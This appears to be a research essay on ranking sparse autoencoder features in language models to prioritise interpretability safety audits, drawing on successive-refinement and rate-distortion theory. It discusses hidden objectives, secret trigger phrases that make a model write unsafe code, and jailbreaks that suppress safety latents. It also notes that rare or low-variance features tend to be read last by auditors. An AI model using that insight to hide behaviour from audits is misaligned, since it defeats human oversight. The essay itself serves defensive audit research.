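# Ordering internal features by importance to prioritize safety audits

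## Why an auditor needs an order, and what "important" can mean

Ordering internal features by importance is a proposed way to plan a safety audit of a large language model, a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can look up every number inside the model, but the raw numbers are hard to interpret, so interpretability researchers try to break them into smaller parts, called features, that a person can examine separately. A large model has far more features than anyone has time to examine, so the problems an auditor can catch depend largely on which features they examine first.

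### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, an activation has 512 numbers. Most numbers in an activation do not stand for a single idea. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of a neuron (one entry in such a list) that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. In their blinded tests on language models of the standard design, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of neurons.

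The common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than its activations have entries, so features share entries. On this view, a feature is a direction in activation space. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) write an activation as a weighted sum of directions, $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where only a few of the weights $f_i$ are nonzero on any one token.

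A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that learns such directions from data. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of weights $f(x)$, and its decoder turns those weights back into an approximate copy $\hat{x}$. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

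Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent, and latent $i$ is active when $f_i(x) > 0$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction $d_i$, and the latents and their directions together form the dictionary. Training has to trade accuracy against sparsity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, minimise $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i$. Each unit of latent activity adds $\alpha$ to this loss, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than $\alpha$.

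A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take the activation $x = (2,\ 3.4,\ 3.7)$ and four latents with directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $d_3 = (0, 0.8, -0.6)$ and $d_4 = (-0.8, 0, 0.6)$. Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with biases of 0, 0, −1 and −1, and leave out the decoder's bias. Multiplying $x$ by each direction gives 2, 5, 0.5 and 0.62. After the biases and the removal of negative values, $f(x) = (2, 5, 0, 0)$. The decoder then returns

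$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 5\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4)$$

Two latents rebuild the activation with a squared error of $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$. The missing piece, $(0, 0.4, -0.3)$, is exactly half of $d_3$. The weak signal along that direction fell below latent 3's threshold, so an auditor who reads only the active latents would not learn of it.

### What an audit looks for

An audit of a model's internals looks for causes of harmful behaviour that ordinary testing may miss, such as an objective the model never states or a phrase that triggers behaviour that never appeared in testing. An early account, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports the interpretability researcher's view that such a check before deployment gives developers a "mulligan", a second try after a bad shot. The case for internal audits has since grown stronger. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026)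 writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an auditor to read in the output.

SAEs have already helped in one such search. Li and colleagues recount how researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and challenged separate teams to find it. One team found it quickly by looking at the latents active when the model responded to prompts about worrying behaviour, and then at training examples that activated the same latents. That team started from a suspicion instead of reading through the dictionary, but an auditor with no suspicion needs some other place to start.

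Inspecting a single latent takes several steps. Cunningham and colleagues first look at the text that activates it. One of their latents, number 556, is active almost only on apostrophes. A language model can then read some of the activating passages, propose a label, and use that label to predict the latent's activity on other text. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Finally, the researchers intervene by subtracting the latent from the activation. When they did this with latent 556, the prediction of the letter "s" fell most, which fits a latent that helps the model write "let's" and possessives.

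Few latents are this tidy. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries received label scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.19 had the promising label "legal terms and court case references". Activating examples can also mislead because they leave out cases where a latent fails to fire. Bussmann and colleagues show a latent for female words that stopped firing on "Lily" after a more specific latent took over that name, a fault known as feature absorption. The first latent's remaining examples still look clean. *Mood Matters* (2026) cautions that some latents may have no readable meaning.

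*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) manually examines the 25 latents that mattered most to a defence of Llama-3.1-8b against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The jailbreak suppressed many of these latents. A dangerous event can therefore consist of a latent failing to fire, which a list of activating examples would not show. The researchers had avoided choosing latents by their written labels, and they found it "quite challenging" to explain behaviour from single latents.

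So a few minutes per latent is a generous assumption, but it is enough to show the size of the job. The largest dictionary that Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, train has about 65,000 latents, and it covers one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. At three minutes each:

$$65{,}000 \times 3 \text{ minutes} = 195{,}000 \text{ minutes} = 3{,}250 \text{ hours}$$

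That is about 1.8 years for someone who works 1,800 hours a year. It would take 2,167 hours at two minutes per latent and 5,417 hours at five. A model with 30 layers and one such dictionary per layer would take 97,500 hours, or 54 working years, at three minutes per latent. At that pace, a team with 100 hours can read 2,000 latents, or 3% of a single dictionary.

Language models can do much of this reading, and they will get cheaper and better at it. This lets auditors examine more latents, but somebody still has to decide which labels to verify and which interventions to run. Conjecture, an AI safety company, warned in late 2022 that automated analyses could have systematic blind spots. If the labelling model has a blind spot on one latent, it probably has the same blind spot on many others.

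### The hope of checking every feature

The original goal was to examine every feature. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, proposed to "identify and enumerate over all features" in order to be confident that a model would never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". Testing cannot give that confidence because it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. With a complete list of features, an auditor could make claims that begin "for all features" and could also catch "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody had thought to test for.

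Conjecture's overview of discussions among interpretability researchers, from the same year, calls this hope "enumerative safety" and credits it to Anthropic. In its simpler form, the claim is that no feature in the network violates some rule. The more ambitious form is that no feature of a certain kind takes part in circuits (features connected across layers) that do something forbidden. The ambitious form is the useful one, because a model needs a feature for fraud to recognise fraud, so finding that feature isn't evidence that the model is fraudulent.

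Both versions depend on a complete list of features, and there are good reasons to doubt that one is possible. *Toy Models of Superposition* concedes that an analyst who extracts features from a finished model has no easy way to know how many there are. It also notes that some features must be very rare, since language models know of people with modest public profiles, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* challenges a deeper premise, that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation. It argues that even if a model does consist entirely of features, many of them may not match any concept a person would recognise.

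Scale turned out to hinder reading features more than extracting them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use. The laboratories have since moved away from complete understanding as the near-term aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months.

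An ordered audit is a form of enumerative safety for an auditor who can't check every feature. The auditor claims only that nothing dangerous turned up among the $k$ latents judged most important, which is weaker than a claim about all features. The usefulness of this claim depends almost entirely on how well importance is judged. Conjecture's overview had already mentioned two other ways to reduce the work, checking a random sample and investigating the safety-critical parts thoroughly. With a random sample, the auditor can at least calculate the odds of including a dangerous latent. If one latent in 65,000 is dangerous, a random 2,000 will include it about 3% of the time. Investigating the safety-critical parts requires the auditor to know first which parts those are.

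The latents of an ordinary SAE come in no particular order. Peter and Søgaard show that shuffling them in any way, with each latent's encoder and decoder weights moved together, leaves the reconstructions exactly the same. To get an order, an analyst can sort a finished dictionary by some statistic or, as Bussmann and colleagues do, train the SAE so that its early latents must rebuild the activation without the later ones. The theory of successive refinement, from information theory, covers when such a coarse-to-fine description needs no extra bits. Both methods require the analyst to decide first what "important" means.

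### Four measures of importance

The simplest answer is the **firing rate**, the share of tokens on which a latent is active. Over $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the latent is active and 0 if not. The result depends on the text and on the threshold; Li and colleagues, for example, count a latent as firing only above 1. Peter and Søgaard found that firing rates fall off roughly as a power law, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20. The thousandth latent on such a list fires about a thousandth as often as the first, or less, and the rarest latents fall below even that curve.

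**Mean squared activation** also takes account of strength:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} f_i(x_t)^2$$

This measure is directly tied to reconstruction error. In the toy case above, deleting latent 1 raises the squared error from 0.25 to 4.25, an increase of $2^2$. Deleting latent 2 raises it to 25.25, an increase of $5^2$. The measure matches the increase in error exactly here because the two directions have length one and are at right angles, but the match is approximate in a real dictionary. When Peter and Søgaard sorted dictionaries after training and kept only the top-ranked latents, sorting by $m_i$ gave better reconstructions than sorting by $p_i$ at every size they tried.

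A good reconstruction matches the model's activations closely, but it doesn't show how the model uses them. Peter and Søgaard note that reconstruction error treats all directions equally, although some matter more to the model's later computation. They report a correlation of about 0.8 between reconstruction error and a measure of how well the model still predicts text from the rebuilt activations. That correlation is fairly high, but it is calculated on whole reconstructions, so one small latent could matter a great deal without affecting it.

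**Behavioural effect** measures the output directly. Let $P_t$ be the model's probabilities for the next token at position $t$, and $P_t^{-i}$ the probabilities after someone removes latent $i$. Averaged over the set $A_i$ of tokens on which the latent is active, the effect is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{t \in A_i} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P_t \,\Vert\, P_t^{-i}\right), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \Vert Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

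The second formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The average is taken only over tokens where the feature is active, so it doesn't depend on how often the feature is active. An average over all tokens would be $p_i b_i$.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same divergence to rank latents for one narrow task. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right name depends on an earlier sentence. The researchers ran the model on a version with a different name, saved the latents' values, and copied them a few at a time into the original run. An algorithm ranked the latents by how far each copy moved the output towards that of the altered sentence, averaged over 50 examples. Producing the same change took fewer latents than principal components (directions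 from a standard statistical method). This ranks latents by their effect on behaviour, but only for one behaviour that the researchers chose beforehand. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour, which suggests that firing statistics alone miss relevant information.

**Expected harm** is what a safety auditor ultimately cares about:

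$$H_i = q_i \, s_i$$

Here $q_i$ is how often the feature acts in real use and $s_i$ is the average damage when it does. The rate $q_i$ can differ a lot from $p_i$. For example, a secret trigger phrase may be almost absent from a sample of web text, but anyone who knows it can type it as often as they like. Someone has to judge $s_i$ by understanding what the feature does and what the consequences are, because it can't be computed from activations.

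The measures also differ in how much work they take, which explains much about current practice. One pass over a body of text gives $p_i$ and $m_i$ for every latent at once. Measuring behavioural effect requires a new run for each removal. Testing 65,000 latents on 100 tokens each takes 6.5 million runs, which is feasible but much slower. Estimating expected harm requires inspecting the latents, which is the work the order is supposed to schedule.

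The five invented latents below show how far the measures can disagree. Ranks are in parentheses, and harm is in dollars per million tokens. For simplicity, each latent acts as often in use as it fires on the sample text. The assumed damage per occurrence, from the top row down, is \$0, \$0.002, \$0.001, \$2 and \$5,000.

| Invented latent | Firing rate | Mean squared activation | Behavioural effect | Expected harm |
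|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "the" | 5% (1) | 0.05 (3) | 0.02 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Text is program code | 3% (2) | 0.75 (1) | 0.3 (4) | 60 (3) |
| A closing bracket is due | 1% (3) | 0.09 (2) | 2.0 (1) | 10 (4) |
| User asks about a drug dose | 0.05% (4) | 0.008 (4) | 0.4 (3) | 1,000 (2) |
| Secret phrase that triggers unsafe code | 0.0001% (5) | 0.0001 (5) | 1.5 (2) | 5,000 (1) |

Each measure puts a different latent first. An auditor who has time for two latents and picks them by firing rate will cover \$60 of the \$6,070 in expected harm, about 1%. Picking by mean squared activation covers \$70. Picking by behavioural effect covers \$5,010, though one of the two latents is the brackets latent.

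Ordering by firing rate would work better with other invented numbers. If every feature did the same damage each time it acted, and acted in use as often as on the sample text, the order by firing rate would match the order by expected harm. Firing rate becomes a poor guide when damage per occurrence rises faster than frequency falls, and only measurement can show whether that happens in real models. Existing methods order latents by firing rate, by mean squared activation, or by training that rewards good reconstruction. Evidence is needed to tell whether such an order helps an auditor who cares about behavioural effect and expected harm.

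## Theory: when a coarse description can be refined without loss

An auditor reading an ordered dictionary may run out of time after any number of latents, so every prefix has to be useful on its own. Information theorists met the same requirement in data compression, where a sender describes some data briefly and later gets room for more detail. Sometimes the sender can simply add to the first message. In other cases, the best long message differs from the best short one from the first bits onward, so a sender who has already sent the short one has wasted some bits.

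### Rate, distortion and refinement

Let $X$ be the data and $\hat X$ the version that the receiver rebuilds from the message. The rate is the number of bits the sender spends per sample, and the distortion is the average error, for instance the average of $(X-\hat X)^2$. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that keeps the average error within $D$:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat X)$$

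Here $d$ is the error on one sample, and the minimum is over all rules for choosing a reconstruction, including random ones. The mutual information $I(X;\hat X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $\hat X$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. No code with average error at most $D$ can use fewer than $R(D)$ bits per sample, but a code that describes a long enough block of independent samples together can get arbitrarily close to that limit.

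For Gaussian (bell-curve) data with variance $\sigma^2$ and squared error, the function has a simple form:

$$R(D) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

With variance 1, an error of 1/4 requires $\tfrac12\log_2 4 = 1$ bit per sample, and an error of 1/16 requires 2 bits. Each additional bit divides the error by four.

Suppose the sender works in two stages. The first message has rate $R(D_1)$ and reaches error $D_1$. An addendum of rate $R(D_2)-R(D_1)$ must then reduce the error to $D_2$. If it does, the two stages together use rate $R(D_2)$, the same as a single message designed for $D_2$ from the start. Data are successively refinable if this is possible for every pair of error levels. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) defines the property for $K$ stages as a single code whose first $k$ parts reach the optimal rate for $D_k$, for every $k$. A perfect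 coarse-to-fine dictionary would have the same property, with latents in place of bits.

### The Markov condition

Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, proved exactly when this is possible. Refinement from $D_1$ to $D_2$ costs nothing if and only if some optimal coarse description $\hat X_1$ and some optimal fine description $\hat X_2$ form a Markov chain with the data:

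$$X \to \hat X_2 \to \hat X_1$$

This means the coarse description adds no information about the data once you have the fine one.

It is easy to see why the condition is necessary. After the second stage the receiver holds both descriptions, so the total rate has to cover the information in both. If the total is only $R(D_2)$, then

$$R(D_2) \;\ge\; I(X;\hat X_1,\hat X_2) \;=\; I(X;\hat X_2) + I(X;\hat X_1\mid \hat X_2) \;\ge\; R(D_2) + I(X;\hat X_1\mid \hat X_2)$$

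The last step holds because $\hat X_2$ has error at most $D_2$, and any description that accurate carries at least $R(D_2)$ bits. The final term, which measures what the coarse description conveys about the data beyond the fine one, must therefore be zero. If it were positive, the sender would already have used bits on information that the best long message leaves out.

In the other direction, Equitz and Cover build a tree-structured code. The sender lists coarse descriptions and, under each, a separate set of refinements. The first message picks a coarse description and the second picks one of its refinements. In *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources*, Kostina and Tuncel (2017) also interpret the condition as meaning that the receiver is as uncertain about the data after both stages as after a single optimal message.

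Coarse descriptions can be refined without loss in many standard cases. Equitz and Cover show this for Gaussian data under squared error and for data from the more sharply peaked Laplacian distribution under absolute error. It also holds for data drawn from any finite set of symbols when the error is the share of symbols the receiver gets wrong, although the optimal coarse code for such data may never use the rare symbols.

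Their counterexample has three values, 1, 2 and 3, with the absolute difference as the error. The middle value has a probability below $3-2\sqrt2$, or about 0.17. At some error levels, the best fine description uses only the values 1 and 3, while the best coarse description also uses 2, which is within 1 of every value. Blurring the two-valued description cannot produce the right three-valued one, so the two descriptions do not form a chain.

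### Long blocks and single samples

For the numbers above, the Gaussian chain starts with a coarse description of variance 3/4. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 3/16 gives the fine description, and adding more independent noise of variance 1/16 gives the data, which has variance 1. The coarse description therefore has a mean squared error of $3/16 + 1/16 = 1/4$, and the fine one has a mean squared error of 1/16. The chain holds because each step adds noise that is independent of everything before it, so a sender who has sent one bit per sample can add the second bit later without loss.

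The tree also reduces the number of comparisons. For a block of $n$ samples, the sender compares the data with $2^n$ coarse descriptions and then with $2^n$ refinements. A one-step code at 2 bits per sample would need $4^n$ comparisons. For ten samples, the tree needs 2,048 comparisons, while the one-step code would need 1,048,576.

These results require long blocks. Suppose instead that the sender describes one Gaussian number at a time. With one bit, the sender does best by reporting whether the number is above or below zero. The receiver guesses 0.80 or −0.80, and the average squared error is 0.363, well above the 0.25 that long blocks allow. With two bits, the best code keeps the cut at zero and adds cuts at ±0.98, splitting each earlier region in two. With three bits, the best cuts are at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. The cuts at ±0.98 are gone, so a sender who began with the best two-bit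 message can't extend it to the best three-bit message. Equitz and Cover write that the best use of three bits "requires advance knowledge that three full bits will be available".

The loss is small in this case. If the sender keeps the two-bit cuts and splits each region as well as possible, the error is 0.0348, about 1% higher than the 0.0345 achieved by the best three-bit code designed from scratch.

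### Limits on the loss

Under squared error, the loss from coding in two stages can always be kept small. Lastras and Berger (2001), in *All sources are nearly successively refinable*, proved that for any data distribution and any two error levels, a two-stage code can keep its loss to at most half a bit per sample at each stage. If the first stage must be perfectly efficient, the second can keep its loss to at most one bit. Feng and Effros (2003), in *Improved bounds for the rate loss of multiresolution source codes*, lowered these bounds to 0.3802 and 0.7250 bits. They also showed that if the second stage must be perfectly efficient, the first can keep its loss below 1.161 bits.

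These guarantees are weak when the description is short. If each of the 512 numbers in a Pythia-70M activation counts as a sample, half a bit per sample is 256 bits per activation, while recording which 30 of 65,000 latents are active takes only about 370 bits. An analyst can't use a bound that large to judge whether the first few hundred latents of a dictionary are well chosen. For very detailed descriptions, where the total runs to many bits per number, the bound does show that keeping to an order adds little to the total.

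In the tree code, the meaning of the second message can depend on the first. An SAE is more restricted because it rebuilds an activation by adding up directions, and a latent contributes the same direction whatever else is active. In *Additive Successive Refinement*, Tuncel and Rose (2003) studied codes with this restriction, in which each stage adds a vector to the last reconstruction. Under squared error, these additive codes still lose nothing on Gaussian data. But on data that are always 0 or 1, they are never lossless, while the tree code is lossless at every pair of error levels.

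An additive code loses nothing only if each correction is statistically independent of the coarse reconstruction it corrects. Hierarchical concepts break this condition. For example, a latent for dogs that fires only where a latent for animals also fires is far from independent of it, and a coarse-to-fine dictionary should contain many such pairs. Feng and Effros bound the loss for additive codes separately. One of their bounds is useful mainly at low rates, and the other depends on the entropy of the data, which is the average number of bits needed to record the data exactly.

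### Stages with different aims

So far, both stages were meant to reduce the same error. In the audit proposal, the stages have different goals, because training orders the latents by reconstruction error and the auditor then examines them for safety.

A mild version of this problem arises when each part of the data has its own error limit. In *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*, Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues studied two correlated Gaussian quantities with a separate limit on the squared error of each. Refinement can then need extra bits, even though it never does for a single Gaussian quantity. With a correlation of 0.8, a first stage that accounts for 40% of the variance of one quantity and 30% of the other can be refined to 60% and 45% without extra bits, because the ratio is still four to three. Refining it to 60% and 60% does need extra bits,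 because at such low rates the best code describes one weighted mix of the two quantities, and the best mix depends on the ratio.

The loss is modest in this setting, at most 0.161 bits when both limits matter at both stages. When the first stage serves only one quantity and the second only the other, the two stages together can use half a bit more than a single message that satisfies both limits.

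The difficulty disappears if error is measured by logarithmic loss. The receiver assigns a probability to every possible value, and the loss is $\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability assigned to the true value. No and Weissman (2017), in *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression*, show that the rate-distortion function is then a straight line, $R(D) = H(X) - D$, where $H(X)$ is the entropy. They conclude that all data with finitely many values and independent samples are successively refinable. This remains true if only the first stage uses logarithmic loss and the second uses another measure of error.

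The code that proves this result offers little reassurance to an auditor. If each item in a block has four equally likely values, its entropy is 2 bits. To reach an average loss of 1 bit per item, the sender describes the first half of the block exactly and sends nothing about the second half. To reach a loss of half a bit, the sender continues to the three-quarter mark. Every stage is optimal, but the short message gives no overview of the block, so an order can be perfectly efficient without running from general to specific.

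This theorem does not cover language models, even though they also train on logarithmic loss, because their loss is on the next token, whereas a dictionary describes activations. The information bottleneck is a closer match. It judges a description of $X$ by how much it reveals about another variable $Y$. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz, 2017) gives each stage its own $Y$. In its network, each layer compresses the output of the layer before, so the last and shortest description corresponds to the prefix that an auditor reads first.

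Refinement can be without loss even when each stage describes a different variable. This can happen when the variables are noisy copies of the same binary data, even if the kind of noise differs between stages. The same is true of Gaussian data with Gaussian noise. In these examples, all the variables depend on the same underlying data, so a bit that helps one stage also helps the others.

Their counterexample removes the overlap. The data consist of two independent parts, $X = (X_1, X_2)$. The short description has to convey information about $X_2$, and the long one about $X_1$. The shortest way to convey $\mu_1$ bits about $X_1$ takes exactly $\mu_1$ bits, which leaves no room for anything about $X_2$. But the long description has to contain the short one, which is entirely about $X_2$. So if the short description conveys anything, the long one needs more than $\mu_1$ bits, and refinement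 without loss is impossible.

Suppose that in an audit, the prefix carries 4 bits about the model's general behaviour and the full description must carry 6 bits about safety. If the two subjects are independent, the nested code takes 10 bits. An auditor who wants only the safety information could get it in 6, so the 4 bits in the prefix are excess.

Real subjects overlap, and the excess then shrinks. A 2026 paper on image codes, Gong and Gong (2026), in *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, gives the exact amount for stages that must each determine some fact about the data. If the first stage determines $T_1$ and the second determines $T_2$, the second stage exceeds its own optimum by

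$$H(T_1 \mid T_2)$$

which is the uncertainty about $T_1$ that remains for someone who knows $T_2$. Let $T_1$ be 6 bits of general behaviour and $T_2$ be 5 bits of safety information, with 2 bits in common. The nested code needs 9 bits and the excess is 4. It falls to zero only if the safety information already determines everything in the first stage. An auditor who wanted to learn about general behaviour anyway has wasted nothing, so the excess is a cost only to someone reading for safety alone.

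### Reconstruction first or meaning first

Gong and Gong then compare two orders for the same data. An ordered image code is a list of numbers in which every prefix decodes to a rough version of the picture. Training usually rewards accurate pixels, so the first numbers encode brightness and broad areas of colour. Gong and Gong wanted the first numbers to encode what a caption would mention.

They prove that the usual order can leave a reader with nothing. Let the data be two independent Gaussian quantities, $A$ with a large variance and $B$ with a small one, and let the caption report only whether $B$ is positive. A code that is optimal for squared error spends all its bits on $A$ until the remaining error on $A$ has fallen to the variance of $B$. That takes

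$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}{\operatorname{Var}(B)} \text{ bits}$$

If $A$ has variance 1 and $B$ has variance 1/256, the first 4 bits contain no information about the caption. Gong and Gong can increase the variance ratio so that the first half of a code with any number of stages contains no information about the caption. The code is successively refinable at every stage, so inefficiency does not cause the failure.

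The theorem shows that an ordered dictionary can fully meet the standard of successive refinement and still have nothing in its first half about a dangerous behaviour, if that behaviour depends on a direction in which activations vary little. How often this happens in language models depends on how much variance the dangerous directions have.

Now suppose the order is reversed, so that the code has to determine the caption $T$ first and reach pixel error $D$ afterwards. Gong and Gong show that the extra rate is at most $H(T \mid \hat X^*)$, the uncertainty about the caption that remains after seeing $\hat X^*$, the best pixel reconstruction at that error. Encoding a yes-or-no fact first therefore adds at most one bit, while leaving it to the reconstruction order can delay it for a long time, depending on the variances.

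Their experimental results were less extreme than the theorem. They trained several codes with the same capacity on the same images and varied the ordering criterion. They then estimated how much information the first quarter of each code gave about the caption, in nats per caption token (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| What decides the order | Caption information in the first quarter | Pixel accuracy in the first quarter |
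|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unordered) | 0.31 | not reported |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.68 | 19.3 dB |
| Captions | 1.97 | 16.5 dB |

The reconstruction order more than doubled the caption information compared with no order, although it was not trained on captions. This is the best evidence here that an order by reconstruction can help with a purpose it was not built for. The reconstruction order still held only about a third as much caption information as the order trained on captions. At a quarter of the length, the caption order was 2.8 decibels less accurate than the reconstruction order, with about 1.9 times the squared error. At full length the gap was 0.1 decibels, and reaching the same accuracy took 73 extra nats out of about 2,500.

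The reconstruction order may look better on images than it would on language models. Captions mostly describe the main objects in a picture, which tend to fill many pixels, but a hidden trigger in a language model need not be prominent. The caption order also depended on captions for 45 million images. An auditor can label dangers that people have already thought of and train a dictionary to put those first, but has no labels for unknown dangers.

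### From bits to reading time

The theorems measure a description's length in bits, but an auditor's workload depends on how many latents they read. Two latents that each take three minutes to inspect can need very different numbers of bits. Recording whether a latent is on or off takes 1 bit per token if it is active half the time, but about 0.08 bits if it is active on 1% of tokens.

Sparse regression codes come closer to the unit an auditor works with. They describe a block of data as a sum of columns from a large matrix, with one column from each of $L$ sections. According to *Sparse Regression Codes* (2019), the encoder can go through the sections in turn, picking the column that best fits the remaining error, so each pick is one stage of refinement. With ten sections and a total of 1 bit per sample, each pick uses a tenth of a bit per sample and multiplies the remaining error by about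 0.87, so ten picks reduce the error to a quarter of its initial value.

The match with SAEs is still loose. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012) cautions that the refinement property belongs to this encoding procedure and "is not an inherent property" of the set of columns. A standard SAE computes all its latents at once instead of working through the remaining error step by step. Each pick in a sparse regression code is also a choice from a whole section, so understanding that one stage would require reading every column in the section.

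Block length is another obstacle. The results for Gaussian data assume that thousands of samples are encoded together, whereas an SAE encodes one activation at a time. An SAE is therefore closer to the single-number code, whose two-bit cut points are not kept at three bits, and small trained dictionaries likewise fail to nest inside larger ones. Newer theory relaxes some assumptions but not this one. Merhav (2025), in *Successive Refinement for Lossy Compression of Individual Sequences*, drops the probability model and treats the data as one fixed sequence, but the upper and lower limits on the rate still meet only as the sequence grows long. The theorems also bound only the average error, so errors on a few samples can be large.

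The most fundamental difference between rate-distortion theory and auditing is that, in the theory, the sender and receiver agree on the codebook in advance, and the effort of learning it isn't counted. An SAE's codebook is its dictionary, and learning it is the auditor's whole job. A short description of an activation is useless to an auditor who doesn't yet know what its latents represent, so an ordering that reduces the number of bits sent may not reduce the hours an audit takes.

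## Theory: why rare items come last, and when an order beats chance

A short description has to omit something, and under the usual measures of error it is best to omit whatever rarely occurs. This is a property of the optimal code, so training a dictionary better would not remove it. An auditor needs to know how late the rare items come, and whether reading latents in order of importance still does better than picking them at random.

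### The threshold for rare symbols

Take data drawn from a finite set of symbols, and count each wrong symbol as one error, whichever symbol it is. Equitz and Cover give the optimal code for this case and credit the formula to Erokhin (1958) and Pinkston (1969). The code has a threshold $\lambda$ that falls as the sender spends more bits. The receiver's version contains symbol $x$ with probability

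$$p(\hat x = x) = \frac{(p(x)-\lambda)^+}{\sum_{x'} (p(x')-\lambda)^+}$$

where the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. A symbol whose probability lies below $\lambda$ never appears in the receiver's version. When it occurs, the receiver gets a commoner symbol instead.

Suppose the symbols $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001. Recording them exactly takes 1.304 bits per symbol. With no bits at all, the receiver always guesses $a$ and is wrong 40% of the time. Once the code uses $k$ symbols, the average error is

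$$D = (k-1)\lambda + (\text{total probability of the unused symbols})$$

Symbol $c$ enters when $\lambda$ falls to 0.099, which gives an error of $0.099 + 0.1 = 0.199$. Symbol $d$ enters when $\lambda$ falls to 0.001, at an error of $2 \times 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003$. At that point, whatever symbol the receiver holds is correct with probability 0.997, and each of the other three has probability 0.001. The receiver's remaining uncertainty is

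$$0.997\log_2\frac{1}{0.997} + 3 \times 0.001\log_2 1000 = 0.034 \text{ bits}$$

so the sender has already spent 1.269 of the 1.304 bits.

| Symbol that enters | Average error | Bits spent | Share of all bits | Bits per further error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| $c$ | 0.199 | 0.377 | 29% | 3.0 |
| $d$ | 0.003 | 1.269 | 97% | 10.0 |

The last column, which equals $\log_2\frac{1-D}{\lambda}$, explains the order. The first bits distinguish $a$ from $b$, where one bit removes one error. The code doesn't use $d$ until removing an error anywhere else takes ten bits. Even then it underuses $d$, which at an error of 0.0015 appears in the receiver's version about half as often as in the data.

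Data of this kind are successively refinable, so every stage is as good as it can be, and $d$ still comes last.

### Switches and Gaussian components

Many features can be active on the same token, whereas only one symbol occurs at a time, so independent on–off switches are a closer match for features than symbols are. The lecture slides *Differential entropy* cover a single switch that is on with probability $p$ below one half. If the permitted error is $p$ or more, the sender needs no bits, because the receiver can assume the switch is always off. When many switches share one limit on total error, the best code brings each switch's error down to a common level $\lambda$, except that it treats every switch rarer than $\lambda$ as permanently off.

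Gaussian data follow the same pattern, with variance in place of probability. For independent components with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and a limit on the total squared error, the slides give

$$R = \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i}, \qquad D_i = \min(\lambda, \sigma_i^2)$$

Engineers call this reverse water-filling. A component whose variance is below $\lambda$ gets no bits. With variances of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.01, the smallest component gets its first bit only after the other three have received a combined 10 bits. By then the total error has fallen from 5.26 to 0.04, less than 1% of its initial value.

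A feature that is active with strength $v$ on a small share $p$ of tokens has a variance of about $pv^2$. If one feature fires 100,000 times less often than another, it must be about 316 times as strong when active to have the same variance.

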